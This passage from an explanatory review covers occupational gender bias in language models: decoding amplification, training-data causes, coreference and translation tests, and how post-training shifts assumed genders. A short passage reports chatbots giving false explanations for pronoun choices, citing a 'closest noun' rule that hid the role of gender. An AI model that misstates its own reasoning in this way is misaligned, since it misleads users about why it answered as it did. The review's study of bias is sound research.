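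The base model mainly shifted its predictions towards men, on top of the differences between jobs that were already in the text. Women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors, with cleaning the only exception. It fell even in personal care, which Dolma associates with women, and this weakened the stereotype by bringing the sector closer to an even split.

Those differences mostly carried over into the base model's output. Thaler and colleagues report a strong correlation between women's share in the text and their share in the output, for every type of prompt and every sampling setting. This is compatible with the shift towards men, because correlation measures whether jobs keep their relative positions, not whether the levels match. If a model lowered women's share by ten percentage points in every job, the correlation would still be perfect. The pattern applies only to the base model, since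 the versions of OLMo 7B trained to follow instructions gave women a much larger share.

The prompt and the sampling setting together explained only 2.2% of the variation in women's share of the base model's output, so the result does not depend on one oddly worded prompt. But most of the variation is presumably between jobs, so the prompt and setting could still have a modest effect on every job. For example, if women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points across jobs, differences between prompts and settings with a standard deviation of 3 points would account for about 2.2% of the variation.

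### How choosing words can create amplification

After a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, a separate rule called the decoding method chooses one. This rule can amplify a gender skew even if the probabilities match the training text perfectly.

Suppose that after "The engineer said that", the probability of *he* is 70% and that of *she* is 30%, and ignore all other words. If the rule for choosing words draws them at random according to their probabilities, about 70% of the engineers will be men over many attempts. If it always takes the most probable word, every engineer will be a man. The second rule turns a 70–30 split into 100–0 without any change to the model. Image classifiers can amplify skews in a similar way, since they usually give only the most probable label.

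Most systems use something in between. One common setting is the temperature, T, which changes each probability p before the draw:

new probability of a word = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, the gap between likely and unlikely words widens. At 0.7, for example, the 70–30 split becomes about 77–23. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of picking the most probable word approaches 100%.

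Two other settings remove unlikely words altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, such as the top 40. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%. The effect of a threshold depends on how skewed the job already is:

| Decoding method | Starting from 70–30 | Starting from 92–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70–30 | 92–8 |
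| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 77–23 | 97–3 |
| Top-p sampling at 90% | 70–30 | 100–0 |
| Always the most probable word | 100–0 | 100–0 |

Top-p sampling with a 90% threshold does not affect the moderately skewed job, because *he* alone falls short of 90% and *she* can still be chosen. In the more skewed job, *he* reaches the threshold on its own, so *she* is never chosen. This matters most for strongly male-typed jobs, where women are already rare in the text.

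A language model's output can give a misleading picture of the model. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exposing the Unsaid* that a word missing from the output may still have had a reasonable probability. They built a tool that collects many sampled continuations and looks up the model's probability for a given word directly, including in contexts where the word never appeared.

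One test gave the model Apertus-8B the sentence "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" with female or male names. Prominent continuations for female names included *nurse* and *teacher*, while those for male names included *professional*, followed by roles such as *soccer player*. The probabilities differed less than these examples suggest. *Lawyer* was almost equally likely after female and male names, and *doctor* was about one and a half times as likely after male names. With 15 names per gender and 15 continuations per name, some of the differences between the two sets of texts could easily be due to chance.

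### Why a skew can grow even under sampling

Decoding is unlikely to explain most of the extra skew that Thaler and colleagues found. None of their four decoding settings always chose the most probable word, and one was plain sampling at temperature 1, which should preserve the model's probabilities. The results were similar across all four settings. At least three other explanations are plausible, but the study was not designed to separate them.

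The prompts may not resemble the text that was counted. Many sentences in Dolma reveal the worker's gender before mentioning the job, for instance by giving a name, but the prompt "On a typical day, the engineer" contains no such clue. The closest match in the training text may be generic descriptions of engineers. If those use *he* more often than other sentences about engineers do, a model that predicts them accurately will generate male engineers more often than the overall count implies. The prediction would then be correct for the prompt, and the apparent amplification would come from comparing it with the wrong part of the text.

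The counting method could also produce a difference. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts with both male and female words, which has a stronger effect on texts with more gendered words. Suppose each gendered word has a 70% chance of being male, independently of the others. Among texts with one gendered word, 70% will be male. Among texts with two, 49% will be all male, 9% all female and 42% mixed. Discarding the mixed texts leaves about 84% male and 16% female. The effect is weaker in real texts, because a story about one engineer normally uses the same pronoun throughout. But if the model's continuations contained more gendered words than the sentences from Dolma, the filter would make the continuations look more skewed.

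The third possibility is that the model learned the general pattern across jobs better than the details of each one. Male words are more common than female ones in the text about most jobs. If a job appears rarely, or the model has not learned its details well, the model may predict *he* because that is typical of jobs in general. This would shift predictions towards men for nearly all jobs, including those that lean female in the text, and that is roughly what happened in OLMo 7B.

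*Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides some indirect support for this last explanation. It compared open models of different sizes on sentences where half of the stereotypical pronouns were male and half female. All of the models favoured male pronouns, but the preference weakened steadily with size among decoders, which write text one word after another. If models trained on the same text differ in this way, the counts alone cannot determine the skew. However, the test recorded only which version of a sentence the model gave a higher probability, so a preference of 55 to 45 in every sentence would look like 100 to 0, as it does when a model always takes the most probable word.

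### Which part of the text is responsible

The correlation between Dolma and OLMo 7B does not show what caused the model's associations. The case for a causal link is in one respect stronger than it would be for people, who can also learn that most engineers are men by visiting a building site. A base model has only its training text, so its associations with particular jobs must come from that text, but it is unclear which features of the text matter. The model might learn from sentences in which *engineer* and *he* appear together, or indirectly, as word vectors can, from other words that appear both near *engineer* and in text about men.

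Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined when the link between text and model appears. They used pairs of sentences that differ in whether they match a stereotype, covering gender, race, religion and other categories. For each pair, they measured how strongly the key words go together in the training text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

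P(a, b) is the probability that the two words appear together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. A positive value means they appear together more often than they would by chance. Unlike a raw count, this measure does not make two words look related merely because both are common.

Before training, the models' preferences had no relation to these values. From about step 2,000, the models consistently preferred the stereotyped sentence more strongly when the text favoured it more strongly. In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, OLMo's successor, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply within the first 7% of the main training stage, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the preference and the ability to predict text develop together because both depend on learning which words go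 with which. The timing fits that explanation but is only correlational evidence.

### Changing the text and training again

Better evidence comes from altering the text, repeating part of the training and comparing the results. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues did this with a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order. Starting from a saved copy of each model, they repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and kept everything else the same, including the order of the documents. Comparing models trained on two different collections would not have isolated the effect of pronouns, because the collections would differ in many other ways.

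The change reduced stereotyped answers in models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the test, the models had to choose a pronoun for a worker, and the largest model switched from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined.

This shows that the frequency of pronouns affects a model's answers, even when that frequency changes only late in training. It is weaker evidence about particular jobs, because Biderman and colleagues changed masculine pronouns everywhere, including in text unrelated to work. A model could score as less stereotyped on such a test by answering *she* more often. If half the jobs in a test were male-typed and half female-typed, a model that always answered *she* would match the stereotype half the time and appear unbiased.

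In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more targeted change to the training text. They gave OLMo 2 models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which worker the pronoun referred to. They selected the sentences that a model got right when the pronoun matched the stereotype and wrong when it did not. They then went back to a copy of the model saved shortly before it gave those answers, and found the documents mentioning those jobs in the text it was trained on between the two points. To reduce bias towards men in male-typed jobs, they changed the pronouns in these documents to female ones and repeated that stretch of training. In a separate experiment on female-typed jobs, they changed the pronouns to male ones.

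The gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences shrank in both experiments and in both model sizes, one billion and seven billion parameters. The edits were small; for male-typed jobs in the smaller model, they affected 12.1% of the documents but only 0.6% of the tokens. Identical training runs can give slightly different results because of how the work is spread across processors, so Nadkarni and colleagues ran each condition three times and also repeated the training on the original text.

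The experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues is the most direct evidence that a model learns gender stereotypes about jobs from pronouns in documents that mention those jobs. It does not show that these pronouns are the only cause, and some bias remained after they were swapped. The experiment changed only a short stretch of text early in training, after the models had already seen thousands of batches with the original pronouns. The remaining bias could come partly from those batches and partly from indirect associations that swapping pronouns does not change. The experiment also swapped every pronoun in a document, whoever it referred to, so it cannot separate the effect of "the engineer said he" from the effect of a "he" that refers to someone else three paragraphs later. The larger model's results are based on only 29 sentences for male-typed jobs and 18 for female-typed ones.

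A related experiment in the same paper suggests that indirect associations can matter. Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as *Paris* and *France*, from the batch just before a model learned it. The model became less likely to learn the fact, but still did far better than a simple guess. The learning stopped only when they removed documents that mentioned either word, a much larger change that affected between 17% and 44% of the documents.

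Developers are more likely to leave out a whole source of text than to rewrite its pronouns. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of training text. Leaving the discussion site Reddit out of a version of the Dolma training dataset brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests. The same change moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests, so it did not consistently reduce all stereotypes.

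The gender result also comes from one training run per mix, and results can vary considerably between runs by chance. Yahia and colleagues looked at ten models trained on identical text from different random starting points. The models' overall bias scores on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Without several runs on each mix, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing Reddit.

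## How models choose a gender in pronouns and translation

The associations a language model learns between jobs and pronouns have the most effect when a text is ambiguous or incomplete. For example, the model may have to work out which of two people *she* refers to, or translate a sentence about an engineer whose gender isn't given into a language that has no gender-neutral word for "engineer".

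### Whom a pronoun refers to

In the sentence "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late," *she* could mean either person. The doctor may have been calling to ask where the nurse was, or to say that she herself was on her way. Both readings remain possible if *he* replaces *she*. A system that picks the nurse for *she* and the doctor for *he* must be relying on the pronoun's gender, because nothing else in the sentence has changed.

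Earlier tests mostly used sentences that have a right answer. The best known is WinoBias, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2018. Each of its 3,160 sentences contains one job that people associate with men and one they associate with women. In some sentences, grammar determines the answer. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", *him* has to refer to the physician. Others require general knowledge, for example that someone overwhelmed with clients is more likely to hire a secretary than to be the secretary.

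Every sentence has a twin with the other pronoun, so one version fits the stereotype and the other breaks it, while the right answer stays the same. The usual measure of bias is the difference in accuracy:

gap = accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype − accuracy on sentences that break it

A system that always followed the stereotype would score 100% on one set and 0% on the other, a gap of 100 points. A gap of zero means the stereotype makes no difference, but the system may still be inaccurate, since random guessing would also produce no gap. Winogender, another test from 2018, is similar but pairs each job with another person, such as a customer or a patient, and includes the pronoun *they*.

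### Sentences with no right answer

WinoBias has been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on it. Partly for this reason, Kotek, Dockum and Sun wrote 15 new sentences for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), similar to the one about the doctor and the nurse. They made four versions of each by swapping the two jobs and the two pronouns, which rules out simpler explanations, such as a model always choosing the person mentioned first. They gave each version to four chatbots three times.

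The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was *she*, and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was *he*. Only 5% of their answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous.

If a system has to guess, some preference for the nurse would be reasonable. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and that either person was equally likely to be late. The probability that *she* refers to the nurse is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. But a system that always gives the more probable answer would choose the nurse every time.

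The models' choices matched people's beliefs about which gender does each job more closely than they matched actual workforce shares. For *he*, the rank correlation was 0.67 with beliefs and 0.50 with US employment figures. For *she*, the two correlations were almost the same (0.49 and 0.46), so the evidence comes mainly from one pronoun. Kotek and colleagues chose jobs that people had rated as strongly stereotyped, which may have favored beliefs in the comparison.

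The stereotype mattered much less when the sentence included names that indicated gender. In sentences such as "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time, although half of these sentences broke the stereotype. People's judgments of lack of fit also weaken when they have clear information about the individual.

The models' explanations were often wrong. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminded a professor that *he* could not go home before the grading was finished. A model identified *he* as the professor and gave the reason that the pronoun refers to the closest noun. When the pronoun was *she*, the model identified it as the teaching assistant and gave the same reason, although *professor* was still the closest noun. This grammatical explanation would have hidden the role of gender from a user who asked for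 reasons. Another explanation suggested that *he* might be the husband of a fashion model in the sentence, although the sentence never mentioned a husband.

### How newer models do

The gap persists, but its size varies a lot between models. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues ran WinoBias on five open models in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026). All five are small compared with the leading commercial models. Because of rounding, the gaps below can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies.

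| Model | Accuracy, fits stereotype | Accuracy, breaks stereotype | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 59.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7% | 70.7% | 20.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94.7% | 78.7% | 16.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95.3% | 83.9% | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 |

Among the three Qwen models, the gap shrinks as the model grows, probably more because larger models interpret sentences better than because their stereotypes are weaker. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added mistakes typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions and misspellings, accuracy fell much further on the sentences that break the stereotype. With errors in about 30% of the words, the largest Qwen model's gap rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points. Models seem to fall back on the stereotype when they cannot interpret the sentence. If so, a small gap on clean sentences may understate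 the gap on text with errors, such as a hurried email.

Models can also add a gender unprompted. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite short texts as journalism or comedy. The models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time when the original used *he* or *she*, but when it used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotyped one. In one rewrite, a social worker of unstated gender became "the nice lady".

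The newest commercial models have been tested with childish phrases rather than jobs. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models phrases about things such as dolls and action figures, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 mostly gave the stereotyped gender, averaging about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (always following the stereotype) to 1 (always reversing it). Both followed the stereotype about equally for feminine and masculine phrases, but other models did not. Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine phrase to a girl but attributed a fair number of feminine phrases to boys, while Mistral Small 4 reversed the stereotype more often for masculine phrases. Because the prompt required a gender, these results show which gender the models guess when asked, not how often they would guess one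 unprompted.

### Why translation forces a choice

In English, "The engineer is tired" doesn't specify the engineer's gender. The usual Spanish translations are *El ingeniero está cansado* for a man and *La ingeniera está cansada* for a woman. The article, the noun and the adjective all change, so a translator has to pick a gender before writing the first word.

The same problem arises in the other direction when the source language has no gendered pronouns. The Hungarian pronoun *ő* means both *he* and *she*, so *Ő mérnök* could be "He is an engineer" or "She is an engineer". In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) put Hungarian sentences about jobs through Google Translate. They found bias against both genders, though much more often against women. The pronouns in the translations were closer to Hungarians' beliefs about jobs than to employment statistics.

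Translation systems sometimes get a person's gender wrong even when the source text makes it clear. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues built a test of this, called WinoMT, from the sentences in WinoBias and Winogender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure", *her* shows that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation that begins *El doctor* is a mistake. All the systems they tested made more of these mistakes when the person's gender didn't match the stereotype for their job. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) applied a similar test to translation from German and found that the bias persisted in most of the five commercial systems tested.

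### Job titles with no gender in the source

When the source leaves the gender open, no single translation is a mistake, and bias only shows up as a pattern across many translations. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, looked for such patterns using 9,805 short English texts that cover all 436 occupations in an international classification. Six systems translated them into French and Greek. For each occupation, the measure of bias towards the masculine was:

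bias = (p − r) / r

Here p is the share of gendered translations that are masculine, and r is the share expected from the reference point. The result can depend heavily on r. Most systems used the masculine for French secretaries more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of people in these jobs in France were women in 2023. With round figures of 80% masculine translations and 10% men in the workforce, the bias is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6 against equal shares, but (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 7 against the workforce.

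The systems chose the masculine far more often than expected from either reference point. Google Translate used it in about 96% of gendered translations into French and 98% into Greek. Even the least skewed system, a version of Meta's NLLB, used it about 80% of the time. On average, a system also gave the same gender in more than 80% of its translations for 374 of the 436 occupations, regardless of what the rest of the text was about.

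Stereotypes mainly affected which jobs were exceptions to the masculine default. All the systems used the masculine for most stereotypically male jobs, such as miner, and for most neutral ones, such as visual artist. Only a few jobs, including nurse and midwife, mostly appeared in the feminine. Across all stereotypically female jobs, the masculine share in French ranged from about 39% to 71%, depending on the system. The training text Dolma has a similar pattern.

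Writers in French and Greek traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, and a system trained on their text will learn to do the same. A masculine noun in a translation therefore does not always mean a man. This could explain why systems usually default to the masculine, but not why nurses are an exception.

### Whether quality scores reward the stereotype

Developers often compare translation systems using programs that score a translation without comparing it to a human one. If those programs give higher scores when a plumber is translated as male, they could lead developers to choose systems that translate plumbers that way. Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, tested for this bias with pairs of translations that were meant to differ only in the worker's gender. Since the source texts left the gender open, both versions should have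 received the same score.

None of the ten scoring programs gave the two versions equal scores. On average, they scored the masculine version higher, and the gap was largest for jobs such as plumber and ship's engineer. They scored the feminine version higher for a smaller group of jobs, including midwife and child care worker. The scores therefore favor the stereotyped translation, in addition to favoring the masculine version overall.

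The directions of these preferences are more reliable than their sizes. Filandrianos and colleagues expressed each difference as a percentage of the range of scores that the program gave, but the average difference for one program was 104%, which would be impossible if the range covered every individual score. They also did not test whether developers who rely on these scores end up with more biased systems.

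### Different answers in different languages

Most of these tests begin or end in English and compare the output with Western statistics. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight models the same question and separately, without mentioning gender, asked them to write scripts and other media about a person in each role.

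When asked directly, the models gave answers close to those of local people, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. In the media they wrote, men were more common, but how much more depended on the language:

| Country and language | Male share when asked | Male share in media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 47% | 62% |
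| Nigeria, Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| United States, English | 41% | 51% |
| Kenya, English | 45% | 51% |
| Nigeria, English | 43% | 51% |
| India, English | 47% | 51% |

The shifts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili were clearly significant, the one in American English was borderline, and the others could be due to chance. An English-only test would therefore have missed most of the problem in India, and missed it for Yoruba speakers in Nigeria. The English figure for media is identical to one decimal place for all four nationalities, which suggests that the four were pooled, so it can't be used to tell whether naming the country changed the stories. In English, later training can also push a model's stories towards women.

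The shift towards men came mostly from roles that the models had called female, such as cooks. Converted to percentages, the male share of cooks rose from 21% when the models answered directly to about 74% in the media they wrote, though this figure should be read with extra caution because the Yoruba translation had confused *cook* with *police officer*. In male-typed jobs, the male share fell from 82% to 76% for engineers, from 70% to 58% for doctors, and from 86% to 67% for legislators. Women's share in these stories therefore fell in cooking and childcare but rose slightly in engineering, where they were still rare.

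Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models learned the skew from film and television, where about three quarters of characters are men. They did not test this by changing the training data, but one result is weak evidence that training data affects the skew. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model later trained on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, was the only one whose stories leaned towards women, though the lean was borderline.

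The size of the gap also depends on how the two kinds of answer are compared. The models answered the direct question on a five-point scale, and counting "most often men" as 75% male is an assumption. A character in a script is classed only as male, female or unclear. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to the same three options, about three quarters of the gap remained.

### What to do when the gender is unknown

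A system that has to guess a person's gender can follow several rules, all of which have drawbacks. Suppose that 90% of nurses are women, and a system translates many sentences about individual nurses whose gender it doesn't know. If it always chooses the feminine, it will be right 90% of the time but wrong about every man. If it chooses at random, with a 90% chance of the feminine, the overall share of men will be correct, but it will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and still wrong about nine in ten of the men. If it chooses each gender with equal probability, it will treat women and men alike but be wrong half the time.

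A model told to be fair could aim for balanced representation or for real demographics. When Kazemi and colleagues told models to include balanced representation, most overshot towards women, and the correlation between GPT-5.1's stories and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Telling models to match the country's real demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably bring the stories closer to the survey. Even a perfect match would copy any inequality the survey recorded, while a deliberately balanced story reflects the developer's view of how things should be. Inventing a balanced set of people in a translated witness statement would be as bad as inventing a stereotyped one.

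Models can instead avoid gender. This is often easy in English, because *they* works for one person, although Gemini sometimes turned a single person into several when rewriting such texts. It is harder in languages that mark gender on nouns and adjectives. Fewer than 15% of the French and Greek translations that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues collected kept the gender open. *GRUFF* (2026), a test of German pronouns, found that models scored about 23% on average with the neutral pronoun *en* and between 61% and 67% with *xier*, another neutral pronoun. Automatic scores may also discourage neutral forms. In *FairTranslate* (2025), a small model's French translations of ambiguous sentences scored highest for masculine versions and lowest for inclusive ones.

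A system can also show both versions. Moirano's *Apple and USC Propose Solution for Gender Bias in Machine Translation* describes a 2024 method that finds each person whose gender is ambiguous and offers every combination of genders. The number of translations doubles with each such person, so a sentence that mentions six workers without giving their gender has 64. A web page could let the reader switch each person's gender separately, but a subtitle or a spoken translation has room for only one version.

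Asking the user avoids the guess, and the models that Kotek, Dockum and Sun tested might have been able to do it. Their answers rarely mentioned the ambiguity at first, but when asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the four usually answered that it could. Asking interrupts the user, which matters little for one email but a lot for a novel. It also works only if the user knows the answer, and someone reading a foreign news report about an unnamed engineer probably doesn't.

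## What later training changes in the gender a model assumes

The chatbots most people use have gone through post-training. In stories about an engineer, these models often make the engineer a woman, whereas the base model OLMo 7B usually made the engineer a man. Post-training seems to raise the share of women in almost every job but keep the jobs in roughly the same order, so secretaries are still among the most likely to be women and carpenters among the least.

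### One model at four stages

The most detailed evidence comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), which compared four saved copies of OLMo 3 7B, a successor to OLMo 7B. One was the base model, and the other three were saved after each later stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and training on automatic rewards. The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

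Each copy wrote short stories about workers in 15 jobs, with and without a university education, at four temperatures. In half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt stated the worker's gender. In the other half, it told the model to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity". A second language model then labelled each worker as male, female or neither. It was right for 90.5% of the stories with a stated gender.

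When the prompt didn't specify a gender, all three later versions of the model were more likely than the base model to write about a woman, with odds ratios of 2.31 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 after preference training and 3.14 after training on automatic rewards. The job had a much larger effect. The odds ratio relative to an artist was 8.21 for a secretary, 7.40 for a nurse, 0.23 for an engineer, 0.14 for a programmer, 0.016 for a mechanic and 0.006 for a carpenter.

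Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The two later increases are less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62).

Temperature also had a surprisingly large effect. Each standard deviation increase multiplied the odds that the worker was a woman by 0.71, so raising it from the lowest setting (0.2) to the highest (1.0) cut those odds by about 60%. This effect was about as large as that of supervised fine-tuning, but in the opposite direction. Giving the worker a university education doubled the odds.

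### How women can become more common while the order of jobs survives

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change. If 40% of the artists in a model's output are women, the odds that an artist is a woman are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. An odds ratio of 3.14 raises those odds to 2.09, which is a share of about 68%. If only 1% of the carpenters are women, the same odds ratio raises their share to about 3%.

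The table below applies the odds ratios from OLMo 3 to an invented starting point, a base model that makes 60% of its artists women:

| Job | Women in base model | Women after all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 92% | 97% |
| Artist | 60% | 82% |
| Engineer | 26% | 52% |
| Mechanic | 2% | 7% |
| Carpenter | 1% | 3% |

After post-training, engineers in the model's output go from mostly men to an almost even split, while nearly all carpenters are still men. Testing only one of these occupations could therefore suggest either that post-training had removed the stereotype or that it had done nothing, depending on which one was tested.

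The order of the jobs in this table cannot change, because the calculation multiplies every job's odds by the same number. The regression that Gadhia and colleagues used also assumes a single effect per training stage for all 15 jobs, so its odds ratios are not evidence that the order stayed the same. The shares for individual jobs are better evidence, and they show that the model remained least likely to write about a woman in the most male-dominated jobs. In the other jobs, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict, and the gap widened with each stage.

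### The same pattern in other models

Thaler and colleagues also tested two later versions of OLMo 7B. OLMo 7B SFT had supervised fine-tuning on a set of example answers called the Tulu 2 mixture. OLMo 7B Instruct then had preference training on a dataset called UltraFeedback. The average skew score fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.21 in the SFT version and 0.25 in the Instruct version, but the Instruct version's skew was towards women in most jobs. Converting the scores for some sectors into women's shares gives roughly these figures:

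| Sector | Dolma (training text) | Base model | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | 32% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Management | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Life and social science | 26% | 22% | 81% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | 30% | 81% |
| Personal care and service | 58% | 52% | 77% |
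| Cleaning | 52% | 54% | 83% |

The odds that the model assumed a woman rose about 17-fold in architecture and engineering but only about fivefold in construction, which left engineers mostly women and builders mostly men. The later versions also only loosely preserved the order of jobs by women's share, as the correlation between that share in Dolma and in the output was strong for the base model but moderate to low for them.

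The SFT version generally fell between the other two, but its published figures don't quite agree with each other. For architecture and engineering, the skew score implies 50% women, while the reported change from Dolma implies about 40%.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a similar pattern in ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that newer models have since replaced. For each of 106 jobs, they asked each model 75 times, in separate conversations, for the opening of a story about someone in that job. They inferred the character's gender from the name, and the inferred gender matched manual labels in 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

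Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, while men did so in only five. Most characters were women even in some jobs that people consider neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the jobs by gender and compared the order with people's ratings of how male each job is, and with US workforce figures. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of jobs:

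tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to people's ratings (0.46 to 0.74) than to the workforce figures (0.34 to 0.66), even though the ratings came from a 2003 study and the workforce figures were recent. For GPT-4o, the difference was small (0.57 and 0.54). The comparison slightly disadvantages the workforce figures, because they often combine jobs that the ratings separate, such as *writer* and *author*.

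Not all models with post-training lean towards women. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), which had models invent people to match answers to a personality questionnaire, up to 98% of the people Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented were women. Llama 3.1 70B shifted towards men when the answers were extreme on one personality scale. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2% between women and men across 25 occupations, even before any correction. It counted stories in batches of 24, and a model that can see its earlier stories can alternate between women and men. Chen and colleagues used separate conversations, which ruled this out.

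Fuentes and Mueller found that instruction tuning generally raised models' internal estimates of people's expertise but left the ranking of demographic groups largely unchanged.

### When the prompt states the gender

Even when the prompt says that the worker is a woman, post-training can change the rest of the story. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the stories varied in content by turning each one into a list of numbers, like a word vector for a whole text, and averaging the distances between the lists.

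In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on the ones about women:

| Stage | Change for men (standard deviations) | Change for women (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.99 | +0.27 |
| After preference training | +0.69 | +0.03 |
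| After automatic rewards | +0.84 | +0.13 |

The last two figures for women are compatible with no change. Together with the original gap, these changes left stories about women about half a standard deviation less varied than stories about men by the end. This could be a sign of stereotyping, if the model associates women with a narrower range of working lives. But the measure captures only how similar the stories are, and they could be similar for harmless reasons.

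Stories also became less positive after post-training, though the drop was smaller for women than for men. This may be because the prompt asked for challenges the worker had faced, and the later versions were better at including them. Job and education had larger effects than gender on how favourably a story portrayed the worker. Teachers were portrayed most favourably and mechanics least favourably, with a gap of 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 between women and men in the base model.

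Post-training made the model's stories about women less varied relative to its stories about men when the prompt stated the gender, but not when the model chose it. A model can therefore write about more women and still respond differently to an explicit request for a story about a woman than to one for a story about a man.

### Did the example answers cause the shift?

The simplest explanation for the rise in women's share is that the model copied example answers with a higher proportion of women than its original training text. This looked plausible for OLMo 7B. Thaler and colleagues found that gendered words near occupations were 61% male and 39% female in its example answers (the Tulu mixture), a more even split than in its original training text (Dolma).

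The overall balance of the examples fits the shift, but the explanation works less well for individual sectors. In the Tulu mixture, 72% of the gendered words for computing and mathematics were male, but the skew score for OLMo 7B SFT implies an almost even split in its output. For installation and repair, 52% of the gendered words were female, but only about 23% of the workers in the output were women.

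Even the overall balance of female and male words in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data doesn't match the model's shift toward women. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male words, a ratio of 1.08 to 1, but fine-tuning multiplied the odds that the model assumed a woman by 2.31. Mentions of the 15 jobs in the data were also mostly male, which should have pushed the model toward men.

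However, the job labels in this count came from the users' side of the conversations, whereas fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the answers. According to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 favours women in its stories, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Chen and colleagues, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same from answers that the job count never examined. The developers also started this fine-tuning from a copy of OLMo 3 they had already trained to reason step by step, so the audited data was only part of the training that separated the base model from the next copy.

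Even a complete count of what is in the training data might not predict what a model writes. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, including a version of OLMo 3, for a story with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% a character called Elias. The name Elias appeared about 53 times per million words in the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, compared with 2,428 times in the generated stories. Only 3.8% of the training stories contained any of the 11 words most typical of the generated ones, such as *lighthouse*, *Elias*, *Mara* and *clockmaker*.

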